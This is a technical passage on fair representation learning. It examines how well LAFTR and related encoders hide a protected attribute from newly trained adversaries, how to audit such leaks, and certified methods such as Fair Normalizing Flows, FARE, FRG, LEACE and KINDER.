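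Biased labels give a different reason to remove group information, because accuracy on such labels is a poor measure of success. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two equally large groups are suitable for a job, but past managers recorded half of the suitable people in group 1 as unsuitable. The recorded base rates are then 0.40 and 0.20. A classifier that identifies suitable people perfectly has no parity gap, but it disagrees with the records for 20% of group 1. It therefore appears to be wrong about 10% of people overall, though all of these apparent errors are mistakes in the records. The two groups' apparent error rates add up to 0.20, the minimum in Zhao and Gordon's bound.

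This doesn't guarantee that an adversary will find the right classifier. The mislabeled images show that removing protected information can spread a bias instead of correcting it. The biased records also can't confirm the assumption that the groups have equal rates of true suitability. Jones and Glocker point out that the same data can fit conflicting explanations of a difference between groups, so someone who knows the field has to decide which differences to preserve.

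The case for parity differs between the two LAFTR datasets. In Heritage Health, hiding age discards valid medical information, although the records may also miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. In Adult, the label is a person's income rather than a manager's opinion of them. If the recorded incomes are accurate, the case for parity depends on how the predictions will be used, such as to decide who sees an advertisement for a well-paid job, rather than on mislabeling. This is true even if discrimination helped to cause the difference in pay.

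## Can the attribute still be recovered from the representation?

A claim that an encoder hides the sensitive attribute can mean three different things:

- **Fooling the training adversary.** The network trained alongside the encoder guesses A no better than chance.
- **Resisting a fresh adversary.** A new classifier, trained on the frozen encoder's output, also guesses no better than chance.
- **Statistical independence.** Z has the same distribution in both groups, so no function of Z can do better than chance, however large it is and however much data it learns from.

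Independence implies the other two results, but neither implies independence. This matters to a data owner because the guarantees for users depend on the statistical distance between the groups, which is zero only under independence.

### Beating a small or slow adversary

The training adversary's score is only a lower bound on the statistical distance, so an encoder that lowers the score may not reduce the distance.

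The gap can widen when the adversary is small, because the encoder can turn an obvious clue into a pattern that the adversary's few hidden units can't represent. The earlier example of odd and even numbers, which a simple cutoff can't separate, is an extreme case.

A can also remain recoverable if the adversary adapts too slowly. Suppose Z is −1 for everyone in group 0 and +1 for everyone in group 1, and the adversary has learned that positive numbers mean group 1. Its score is 1. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone and its score falls to −1, although Z still reveals A perfectly. LAFTR's descent step rewards this swap more than hiding the group, which would give a score of 0. The adversary then adapts, the encoder can swap back, and the two may repeat this cycle with an average score near zero.

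Xie and colleagues avoid adversaries for both reasons: adversarial training gives no general upper bound on the leak, and it is unstable.

### LAFTR's own test

Madras and colleagues tested their Heritage Health encoders by training a new adversary on each representation to predict a patient's age group. They also measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions based on how similar points are within groups compared with across groups.

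| Encoder | MMD | Fresh adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer-Unfair | 0.011 | 0.787 |
| Transfer-Fair | 0.0014 | 0.784 |
| Transfer-Y-Adv, without reconstruction | 0.0011 | 0.786 |
| Transfer-Y-Adv, with reconstruction | 0.000034 | 0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.000027 | 0.761 |

Always guessing the larger age group is right about 74% of the time. The fresh adversary beat this by 4.7 percentage points on Transfer-Unfair and by 2.1 points on LAFTR, so LAFTR removed more than half of the advantage. If the test used about 6,700 patients, as estimated earlier for the transfer tasks, the standard error is about half a point, so the remaining advantage is probably real. The methods that protect only the Charlson prediction hardly reduced the advantage.

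A low MMD in the table does not show that the attribute is hard to recover. Transfer-Y-Adv with reconstruction has almost as low an MMD as LAFTR, yet a newly trained adversary predicts the attribute from its representation as accurately as from Transfer-Unfair's. Madras and colleagues interpret this as evidence that LAFTR does more than match simple statistics of the two groups. But MMD with a fixed-width kernel also depends on the scale of Z. With the kernel they used, a representation that is 0 for one group and 0.005 for the other has a squared MMD of 0.000025, although it reveals everyone's group.

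The training objective may also allow some of the remaining signal, because this LAFTR encoder was trained against the equalized odds adversary, which permits Z to reveal age through the Charlson label. In the version of the data that Balunović and colleagues use, which splits age at 60, 79.0% of one age group and 48.3% of the other have a positive label. An adversary given only the label would predict the age group correctly for 69% of patients, compared with 64% for always naming the larger group. That advantage is bigger than the one left in LAFTR's representation, though the figures for a split at 70 would differ. A fairer test of this encoder would measure the leak separately for patients with each label.

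### What accuracy near the majority rate can conceal

Accuracy only two points above the majority rate could still mean a large leak. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 740 belong to the larger group and 260 to the smaller one, and that we compare three rules for guessing who belongs to the smaller group.

| Rule | Smaller group, marked | Larger group, marked | Accuracy | Discrepancy | Balanced accuracy |
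|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark nobody | 0 of 260 | 0 of 740 | 74.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Cautious | 21 of 260 | 0 of 740 | 76.1% | 0.08 | 54.0% |
| Broad | 260 of 260 | 239 of 740 | 76.1% | 0.68 | 83.9% |

The cautious and broad rules are equally accurate, but a hostile user with the broad rule can reject every member of the smaller group while accepting two thirds of the larger one.

In general, let p be the larger group's share and suppose the most accurate possible adversary is right with probability p + e. The statistical distance then satisfies

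e / (1 − p) ≤ Δ* ≤ 1 − (1 − p − e) / p

The distance could be between 0.08 and 0.68 for LAFTR, and between 0.18 and 0.71 for Transfer-Unfair. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from accuracy alone whether LAFTR's representation has the smaller distance. Even if no adversary could beat the majority rate, the distance could still be 0.65. All of this assumes that the fresh network was the best possible one, which nobody checked.

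Madras and colleagues' argument for weighting both groups equally in training also applies to testing. Evaluators should train the fresh adversary with equal group weights and report its test discrepancy d or its balanced accuracy, (1 + d)/2. AUC is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on group sizes or a cutoff, but it doesn't directly bound the demographic parity gap of a classifier that uses the representation.

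### A fresh adversary of the same size

Experiments on text give the clearest evidence that a protected attribute can still be recovered when the training adversary fails to predict it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets at a time to predict either a tweet's sentiment, based on emojis they had removed, or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was exactly 50%, which avoids the problem with majority rates.

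During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new adversary with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Fresh adversary, ordinary encoder | Fresh adversary, adversarially trained encoder | Discrepancy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
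| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

In the first row, the training adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Adversarial training reduced the leak in every case, but only by a small fraction for gender and age.

The fresh adversary had no advantage in size or data, so neither can explain why it did better. Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder would hide the attribute only for the tweets it was trained on. When they trained fresh adversaries on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the training adversary couldn't keep up with a changing encoder. They also found that tweets for which nearly all of ten fresh adversaries guessed the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the adversaries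 split evenly. This fits the explanation because a rare word appears in few batches, which gives training few chances to remove what it reveals.

For sentiment and race, a fresh adversary was also trained on 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder. Its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, increasing the discrepancy from 0.12 to 0.19. This test is closer to a real user's situation, and the result suggests that testing on the encoder's own training data makes the encoder look safer than it is.

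Strengthening the training adversary helped only somewhat. On the same task, training against five adversaries at once reduced the fresh adversary's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender but not with race. Restarting the adversary at intervals, or training it for a while before its gradients reached the encoder, didn't improve results further. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

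These encoders used cross-entropy and gradient reversal, so the exact figures don't apply to LAFTR. Removing information about a protected attribute is also much harder with tweets than with a table of a few dozen columns.

### A fresh adversary of another kind

Real users needn't choose a model like the training adversary. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size:

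usable information = (lowest cross-entropy in V without seeing Z) − (lowest cross-entropy in V given Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information I(Z; A). For a smaller family, it can be far lower. In the example of odd and even numbers with equal groups, Z contains one bit of information about A, but a family of cutoffs can use almost none of it.

Processing Z can't increase its mutual information with the attribute, but it can increase the information that a given family of classifiers can use. For example, if a binary attribute is encoded in whether Z is odd, a user who computes that first lets even the simplest classifier recover the attribute. An encoder that defeats one family of adversaries may therefore fail against the same family with a preprocessing step added.

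On the Adult, German credit and Heritage Health datasets, Xu and colleagues trained encoders against several families of neural networks and then attacked each encoder with all of them. The encoders worked well against the family used in their training, but other families usually extracted more information about the protected attribute. Xu and colleagues also prove that a sample of size n is enough to estimate the usable information for one family, with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√n if the family isn't too complex. An owner can therefore make a reliable statement about a specified family, but not about all users.

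Balunović and colleagues attacked LAFTR and two other adversarial methods on the Adult dataset. LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units, and the stronger attack used three layers of 200 units. For the other two methods, a simple preprocessing step made the attack stronger. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy.

| Method | Same family as in training | Stronger attack |
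|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

The most striking case is MaxEnt-ARL, which trains its encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's output. It appeared to hide sex perfectly from the family of adversaries it was trained against, but a modified attack predicted sex correctly 85% of the time. The LAFTR result is a little less damning than it seems, because this encoder (with γ = 2) hadn't hidden the attribute even from an adversary of the original size, and a larger γ might have hidden more. But the larger network still raised the discrepancy from 0.44 to 0.69, so a test with only the small adversary badly underestimates what a hostile user could recover.

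The trade-off with accuracy doesn't fully explain such failures, because adversarial training also rarely succeeded on the four clusters, where a perfect encoder exists. The share of people whose group an attacker could recover varied widely across the 100 seeds that Balunović and colleagues tried. They attribute this to an optimization problem that gradient methods usually can't solve exactly, and to the restricted family of adversaries.

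### A large replication

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger test of eight methods on six datasets, with 15 random splits of each. They varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then tried to predict the sensitive attribute from each encoder's representation using automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of models and settings. The experiments took about 225,000 model fits, plus another 110,000 for these automated attacks.

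Four of the eight methods add randomness to the representation or round it to a few possible values. At high fairness weights, attacks on these four did little better than guessing. The other four methods give each record a fixed, finely graded vector, and attacks on them did much better than chance at many or all weights. One of these is the adversarial method, a gradient-reversal network related to LAFTR. On COMPAS, its predictions became fair at high weights while its representation still revealed race, so an owner who checked only the predictions would have missed the leak. One suggested reason for such results is that when the label and the attribute are correlated, a weak classifier looks fair because it predicts the label badly.

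Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the division. They argue that a deterministic network with a one-to-one activation function gives different records different representations, so I(Z; A) equals I(X; A) in every layer and training cannot reduce it. LAFTR uses the leaky rectified linear unit, which is one-to-one.

As stated, however, the theorem is too strong, because a layer's weights can map different records to the same value before the activation function is applied. In the four-cluster example, the one-number representation z = tanh(x₁) uses a one-to-one activation but ignores x₂. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so z contains no information about A.

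The theorem is more accurate for a finite table, where a layer with arbitrary weights will almost always give different records different representations. Even then, the information about the attribute may be in decimal places so small that no realistic adversary would find it. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that computers round numbers anyway. The theorem explains why exact independence is hard to reach, but it is of little use for judging how well a representation resists a newly trained adversary, for which their experiments are better evidence.

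One weakness of those experiments is that each model's settings were chosen for accuracy without any fairness term, and then only the fairness weight was changed. Adversarial training is sensitive to settings, so a search aimed at hiding the attribute might have produced better encoders. But three of the four methods that leaked the attribute don't use an adversary, which suggests that replacing the adversary isn't enough by itself to prevent leakage.

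### Adversaries that do worse than a constant answer

Some published comparisons look much better for the encoders. Klein and Nabi report how accurately newly trained adversaries predict sex on Adult for eight methods, with accuracies from 0.62, for their own method, to 0.68. About 67% of the people in Adult are men, so an adversary that always predicts "man" would be at least as accurate as the adversaries for six of the eight methods.

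No encoder can push a competent adversary's accuracy below 0.67, because the adversary can always guess the more common sex. An accuracy of 0.62 must therefore be due to the test. The adversary may have been badly trained, or trained with equal group weights and then scored by plain accuracy. In the second case the leak could be substantial, since a classifier that is right about 62% of men and 62% of women has a discrepancy of 0.24. Differences between accuracies below 0.67 reflect the adversaries, so they can't show that one encoder hides sex better than another.

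Two other figures support this reading. The list gives 0.65 for MaxEnt-ARL, for which Balunović and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 85%. In a separate comparison on Adult, Klein and Nabi report a demographic parity gap of 0.13 for income predictions from their own method. By LAFTR's theorem, those predictions alone serve as a test for sex with a discrepancy of 0.13, or 56.5% balanced accuracy. The two comparisons follow different protocols, so the encoders may not be identical.

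Klein and Nabi took most of the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so the adversaries probably differed as well. They acknowledge that no test can guarantee protection against every unseen attacker. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, they doubled the adversary's capacity, which raised its accuracy at identifying people from 0.7% to 0.9%. They don't report a similar check for Adult.

### Is partial removal enough?

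A defender of LAFTR can reply that most users of the representation are indifferent to fairness rather than hostile to it, and will use any remaining information about the protected attribute only as far as it improves their predictions.

Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, roughly the rates in Adult. The representation leaks one bit, which is 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women and carries no information about income beyond what it reveals about sex. A hostile user can select people by this bit and produce a demographic parity gap of 0.20. The bit is much less useful to an indifferent user, because it changes the estimated chance of a high income only from 19% to 23%, whereas knowing a person's sex would change it from 11% to 31%. Using the bit would change predictions only for people already close to the cutoff.

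LAFTR's transfer results fit this defense. The equalized odds gap was smaller with its representations than with raw records on all ten medical conditions, even though a newly trained adversary could still predict age better than chance.

This argument has limits because weak clues add up, as with the ten drugs, and a capable model trained only for accuracy will combine them whenever that helps. The argument also gives up much of LAFTR's original appeal, which was that owners wouldn't have to trust their users. An owner who releases a partly cleaned representation can reasonably use measured gaps on several tasks to argue that ordinary classifiers tend to be fairer on it, but can't claim that discrimination is impossible.

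### How to audit an encoder

An audit can only raise the lower bound on the statistical distance. If one adversary reaches a discrepancy of 0.26, some user can produce a demographic parity gap of 0.26, and no number of failed attacks changes that. A low result means only that these particular attacks failed. Its value depends on how hard the auditor tried, so the procedure matters as much as the number:

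1. Freeze the encoder and apply it to people whose records played no part in its training. Divide them into one part for training adversaries, one for choosing among them and one for the final measurement.
2. Train several kinds of adversaries, such as logistic regression, boosted trees, nearest neighbors and neural networks, including some much larger than the training adversary. Rescale the entries of Z first, so that a clue isn't missed merely because its numbers are tiny.
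3. Give both groups equal weight. Choose the best adversary and its cutoff on the second part of the data, then report its discrepancy on the third with a margin of error. For an equalized odds encoder, do this separately for each label.
4. Run the same adversaries on the raw records and on an encoder trained with γ = 0. If they can't find the attribute there either, the adversaries are too weak for the test to mean anything.
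5. Increase the amount of training data in stages. If the discrepancy is still rising at the largest size, a user with more data could do better. The probes of FairTFM, with at most about 1,900 training rows, leave this question open.
6. Repeat the whole process for several encoders trained with different seeds, and report the spread and the worst case. The owner should also audit the exact encoder it plans to release, because a good average doesn't protect anyone from a bad run.

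With 10,000 people in the final part and groups as unequal as in Adult, the standard error of the discrepancy is about 0.01, which is precise enough for most purposes. Finding the right people is harder, because a result for one population may not hold for another. Lechner and colleagues note that applicants can differ between universities, between programs and from year to year. An owner should therefore audit with data from each important group of users, include in the adversary's input whatever those users already know about people, and repeat the audit when the population changes.

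## Replacing the training adversary with a bound or a direct removal step

An audit can show that an encoder leaks at least a certain amount, but a data owner who wants to promise fairness needs an upper limit. A certificate gives an upper limit on the unfairness of every possible downstream classifier, which is either proven or holds with a stated probability.

LAFTR's theorem has the form of a certificate but doesn't supply the number, because nobody can compute the best adversary's score for an ordinary neural network encoder. Jovanović and colleagues set out what a practical certificate for demographic parity has to do:

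- It holds with high probability for the owner's actual sample, and not just on average over all the samples the owner might have drawn.
- It allows for the limited size of that sample.
- It makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed.
- It makes no assumptions about the user's model.
- It comes out below 1 on real data, since no demographic parity gap can exceed 1.

Like LAFTR, methods that limit mutual information, such as that of Song and colleagues, fall short because they only estimate the quantity the bound needs.

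### Fair Normalizing Flows: an encoder that can be undone

Balunović and colleagues make the best adversary computable by restricting the encoder. A normalizing flow is a neural network in which every step is reversible, so each output comes from exactly one input. Their method, Fair Normalizing Flows, trains one flow for each group, f₀ and f₁. An ordinary network can send many records to the same z, and adding up all their densities is intractable. With a flow there is only one record to look up:

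density of z in group a = (density of the record f_a⁻¹(z) in group a) × (how much f_a⁻¹ stretches space around z)

Suppose the data have a single column, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in group 1. The encoders f₀(x) = x and f₁(x) = (x − 2)/2 give both groups the same standard normal distribution. Group 1's encoded density at z = 0 is twice its original density at x = 2, because f₁ halves the distances between people.

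If both groups' densities can be computed, the best adversary can be computed too, by predicting whichever group has the higher density at z. As shown earlier, when the groups are equally large, this adversary is correct with probability (1 + Δ*)/2, where Δ* is the statistical distance between the two densities.

For continuous data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the density of the records in each group.
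2. Train the two flows and a classifier to minimize a weighted sum of the classification error and the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the encoded groups. These divergences average the logarithm of the ratio between the densities. Unlike the yes/no answers of the best adversary, they have useful gradients, and Δ*² is at most a quarter of their sum.
3. Draw records from each group, encode them and compare how often the best adversary answers 1. About 3,500 records per group are enough to keep the sampling error below 0.05 with 95% probability.

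For categorical data, the owner can find the mapping with the smallest distance without any training. The owner sorts the possible records by how common they are in each group and gives the same code to records of equal rank. In the relationship column from earlier, this pairs husbands (60% of men) with unmarried women (60% of women), and unmarried men with wives. This gives the code that swaps 0 and 1 for women, which hides sex perfectly, but a user can't learn anything about marriage from it. To limit such losses, Balunović and colleagues also match records separately within each predicted label, and choose at random between the two mappings.

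### What happens if the density estimate is wrong

The certificate's accuracy depends on the estimated densities. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in statistical distance, the true Δ* is at most ε larger than the calculated one. In the one-column example, suppose group 1's true mean is 2.5 but the owner estimates it as 2. The calculated distance is 0, but the means of the encoded groups are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, so the true distance is 0.10.

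Testing the calculated adversary on real people doesn't fix this. If the densities are wrong, it is no longer the best adversary, so its score is another lower limit on what the best adversary could achieve.

An owner usually can't tell how large ε is. The Adult experiment uses seven categorical columns, which allow more than 300,000 combinations, but has only about 24,000 training records. Without assumptions about how the combinations relate, nobody can say how accurate a density estimate from so few records is. Jovanović and colleagues make the more general objection that guaranteed density estimates require restrictive assumptions, for example about how smoothly the density varies.

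Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the exact error is often intractable and suggest that regulators could oversee density estimation. They also trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to predict the attribute, and these stayed within the calculated bounds. This result is encouraging, but it only tests the bounds against the networks they trained.

### Results and costs of the flows

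On Adult, the calculated upper bound on an attacker's accuracy at guessing sex was 61.1%, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. The corresponding attack on LAFTR had reached 84.6%. Income prediction was 84.4% accurate, compared with 86.1% for LAFTR. An ordinary network trained on the same seven columns also reached 84.4%, so the flows barely reduced accuracy. This is theoretically possible because a bound of 61.1% corresponds to a distance of 0.22, slightly more than Adult's base rate gap.

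On a dataset of US communities, accuracy dropped little until the distance fell below the base rate gap. The label is whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median, and it is positive for about 71% of one group of communities and 18% of the other, a gap of 0.53. Accuracy was 85% at a distance of 1.00, 83% at 0.53, and 69% at 0.23.

Using the flows can also lower accuracy indirectly, because density estimation works better with fewer columns. On Heritage Health, dropping columns reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1%. Removing information on age then reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points, about as much as dropping the columns had.

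Balunović and colleagues say that the flows need no reconstruction term because an invertible encoder preserves all the information in a record, but this holds only for someone who knows A and can therefore choose the right flow to reverse. The marriage code shows how much information a downstream user, who doesn't know A, can lose. In their transfer test, however, the loss was small. Training the flows with Charlson labels reduced the distance between age groups from 0.99 to 0.31, while accuracy stayed at 73.8% on the condition MSC2a3 and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% on METAB3.

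### FARE: a representation with few possible values

FARE avoids density estimation by allowing only a limited number of representations, one for each leaf of its decision tree. The tree sorts people by questions such as whether they are older than 24, and each leaf's z consists of the median or most common value of every column among the people in it. One tree that Jovanović and colleagues trained on US census data has only six leaves, one of which contains college graduates over 24 who work in management, business or science.

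An ordinary decision tree chooses questions that separate the labels. FARE's tree minimizes

(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_A)

where G = 2p(1 − p) is the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a leaf is, and p is the share of people in the leaf with a value of 1. It is 0 if everyone is the same and 0.5 for an even split. The tree therefore looks for leaves in which people have the same label but belong to different groups. As in LAFTR, a larger γ puts more weight on fairness.

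With finitely many leaves, the best adversary simply answers with the group that is overrepresented in each leaf. Its balanced accuracy is

S = Σ P(leaf) · max( P(A = 0 | leaf) / 2P(A = 0), P(A = 1 | leaf) / 2P(A = 1) )

and the demographic parity gap of any classifier is at most 2S − 1. If the three entries of the relationship column are the leaves, S = 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.80. The bound is then 0.60, the same distance as before.

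An owner doesn't know these probabilities exactly, so FARE replaces them with cautious estimates:

1. Use the training data to put limits on the overall share of each group.
2. Use held-out people to put an upper limit on each group's share in every leaf. These limits come from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for a sample of any size.
3. Use other held-out people to estimate how common the leaves are, and add a margin for sampling error.

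The three steps may fail with probabilities of 0.005, 0.04 and 0.005, so the certificate holds with a probability of at least 95%. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the user's model, but the owner needs an independent sample from the population on which people will use the representation.

### What the certificate costs

Using more leaves preserves more information, but each leaf then contains fewer people, which makes the limits looser. Suppose the two groups are the same size and every leaf contains equal numbers from both, so the true distance is 0. With 10,000 held-out people spread evenly over the leaves, the second step alone gives a certificate of about 0.09 for 10 leaves and about 0.51 for 200. More data would help, and certificates were tighter for a national census dataset with 1.4 million training records than for its California portion with 166,000.

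On Heritage Health, a classifier trained on one FARE encoder's representation predicted the Charlson label with 79.3% accuracy. Its measured gap was 0.262, and the encoder's certificate was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate. With the most accurate FARE encoders, classifiers were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the raw data. FARE trains in seconds, whereas the other methods compared took minutes or hours.

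Transfer to new tasks is much weaker. The table gives the best accuracy on four conditions among encoders whose measured gap stayed within a limit. FARE's certificates are in brackets. The second column uses the rates that Pouget and colleagues report for the same version of the data.

| Condition code | Always giving the commoner answer | Flows, gap ≤ 0.20 | FARE, gap ≤ 0.20 | FARE, gap ≤ 0.05 |
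|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 75.0% | 69.8% (0.48) | 66.1% (0.12) |
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 71.9% | 73.2% (0.72) | 72.1% (0.43) |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 68.9% | 74.4% (0.55) | 69.5% (0.12) |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 73.0% | 67.4% (0.48) | 63.0% (0.12) |

Where FARE's certificate was as low as 0.12, users' predictions were only one or two points more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. The certificate was around 0.5 when predictions were clearly better. An owner could truthfully publish a certificate of 0.5, but a user could still accept 70% of one group and 20% of the other.

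Each certificate applies to one fixed encoder. An owner who certifies 20 encoders on the same held-out data and releases the one with the lowest bound no longer has 95% confidence in that bound. Allowing each certificate an error probability of only 0.25% would restore 95% confidence but loosen the bounds.

FARE can also certify equalized odds by applying the same steps separately to each group of people who share a label. The certificates cover only the label the owner used, and at high accuracy they became much looser than those for demographic parity.

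### FRG: propose, attack, then test

Luo and colleagues let the owner choose the limit in advance. Their method is called FRG, short for Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees. The owner picks a limit ε on the demographic parity gap and an acceptable probability of failure δ, such as 0.1. FRG then either returns an encoder or reports "No Solution Found":

1. Set aside a tenth of the training data for the final test.
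2. Use the rest to train an encoder that allows a decoder with access to A to reconstruct the records, subject to an estimate that the encoder will pass the test. A training adversary supplies this estimate. Because training checks the same data over and over, Luo and colleagues make the estimate deliberately cautious.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a separate adversary to predict A from its output.
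4. Apply this adversary to the people set aside and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Return the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

If the encoder fails, FRG doesn't try another one on the same test data, since some unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

On Adult, the final test involves about 2,500 people, of whom roughly 820 are women, so FRG can form about 820 pairs of one man and one woman. Suppose the adversary outputs 1 for 30% of the women and 25% of the men. The measured difference is 0.05 and the interval extends to about 0.086, so the encoder passes with ε = 0.12 but not with ε = 0.08.

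### What FRG's guarantee leaves open

Luo and colleagues' proof assumes that the final test uses the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a network trained by ordinary gradient methods. The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of people tested, but not for a weak adversary. In the example where Z is even for one group and odd for the other, the encoder would pass against an adversary that can only use cutoffs, and testing more people would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. FRG therefore audits the encoder with a valid margin of error but, unlike FARE, does not bound the best possible adversary.

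The 90% confidence means that in at least 90% of runs, FRG returns either a fair encoder or none at all. If every proposed encoder were unfair, FRG could still satisfy the guarantee by rejecting 90 out of 100 and returning the other 10, all of them unfair. This mattered little in the experiments because FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs.

### How often LAFTR broke the limit

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with LAFTR and five other methods on three datasets, training each method on 20 different samples for every limit:

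| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Tasks | Limits on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Income; sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | Sex | Charlson label; age over 50; sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Income (California census) | Marital status, five groups | Income; marital status | 0.16 to 0.48 |

They tuned every method on validation data for the first task to keep the gap below the limit if possible. LAFTR could keep it below the limit on that data, but exceeded the limit on test data for the same task with what they call "a large probability". They plot the failure rates. According to their summary, each competing method either exceeded the limit in at least a tenth of runs or predicted less accurately than FRG.

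LAFTR failed more often when the user's task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself, especially with small limits. The same was true on the Heritage Health transfer task, which was to predict age. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs on every task.

Part of this difference comes from the safety margin. If an owner tunes LAFTR until its validation gap is just below 0.04, chance alone will push the test gap above 0.04 in many runs. FRG leaves room for such errors. Tuning LAFTR to a gap of 0.02 would have made it look safer, though probably less accurate. But the margin wouldn't explain why LAFTR did worse on new tasks than on the one used for tuning. That result is stronger evidence that its representations still contained information users could exploit.

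Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would have about a one in five chance of failing at most twice in 20 runs.

FARE also stayed within the limits with high probability. FRG tended to predict better, especially at small limits, and Luo and colleagues criticize FARE's certificates as often several times larger than the limit the owner wanted. The comparison is a little unfair to FARE, whose certificates are looser partly because they hold against even the best adversary.

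### LEACE: making the averages equal

Linear concept erasure removes information about an attribute from existing vectors without an adversary. The best-known method is LEACE (2023). *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan et al., 2026) describes it as a formula that prevents all linear classifiers from detecting the attribute while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, this means making their average vectors equal. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups, so a logistic regression trained to predict the attribute can do no better than a constant prediction.

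In the four-cluster example from earlier, group 0 averages (0, 3) and group 1 averages (0, −3), so LEACE sets everyone's x₂ to 0. This hides the group completely, but it also makes the label unpredictable, because the label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The earlier solution of flipping the signs for group 1 hid the group equally well and kept the label predictable.

Now suppose instead that the sensitive attribute is whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Both groups then have an average of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a user can tell everyone's group by multiplying x₁ by x₂.

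LEACE guarantees that the representation has the same average in each group. Mogharabin and colleagues list a stronger guarantee, independence between A and every linear function of the representation, but equal averages don't imply equal distributions. Suppose z is 1 for half of group 0 and −1 for the other half, while in group 1 it is 2 for a fifth of people and −0.5 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but a classifier that accepts everyone with a positive z accepts 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. LEACE therefore doesn't bound the demographic parity gap, even for users who apply a cutoff to a linear score.

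### KINDER: equal averages of many functions

KINDER extends the idea to nonlinear patterns, in three steps:

1. Replace each vector z with several hundred numbers of the form cos(ω · z + b), where ω and b are random. A linear function of these numbers can be a complicated function of z.
2. Calculate a prototype for each group, which is an average over its members. First-order prototypes are the averages of the new numbers. Second-order prototypes describe how the numbers vary together, and higher orders describe further features of the distribution.
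3. Find the directions in which the prototypes differ between groups, and project them out of everyone's representation.

KINDER needs people's group labels to calculate the prototypes, but not to encode new people. It can work on a finished encoder or as a layer during training.

Mogharabin and colleagues prove that if the prototypes are exact and the projection removes every direction in which they differ between groups, the chosen prototypes are equal across groups afterward. This gives full independence only under stronger conditions, such as when the chosen prototypes determine the whole distribution of the cleaned representation. The researchers state that the projection does not remove all dependence. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover classifiers that rely on a difference the chosen prototypes don't capture.

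That gap can be wide, because with two groups and first-order prototypes, KINDER removes only one of several hundred directions. A user with a nonlinear model may be able to work out most of z, including the sensitive attribute, from the remaining directions. The table gives results for tweets, with the author's dialect as the sensitive attribute. Dependence is measured by HSIC, relative to the representation before projection.

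| Prototypes | Directions removed | Relative size of the change | Dependence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1 | 0.155 | 97.5% |
| Up to second order | 3 | 0.362 | 68.7% |
| Up to third order | 4 | 0.540 | 43.3% |

Higher orders removed more dependence but changed the representation much more, and even the strongest version left more than 40% of the dependence in place. Mogharabin and colleagues measure dependence and gaps in predictions, but they don't report how well a newly trained adversary can recover the attribute. Such adversaries have often succeeded elsewhere, so an owner should run that test before releasing anything.

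In three runs on the Bios biographies, the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 19.6 percentage points to 13.0 with LEACE and 14.3 with KINDER. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.4% with LEACE but rose to 82.1% with KINDER. The increase with KINDER may come partly from the cosines, which give the new classifier more patterns to use.

On hospital records, the gap between racial groups in predictions of death averaged 20.6 points without KINDER and 22.1 with it over three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3. The drop from 23.2 to 15.4 points seen in a single run was therefore probably luck.

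Both removal methods are quick to fit. On the hospital records, LEACE took 1.4 seconds and KINDER took 3 to 9 seconds, depending on the order.

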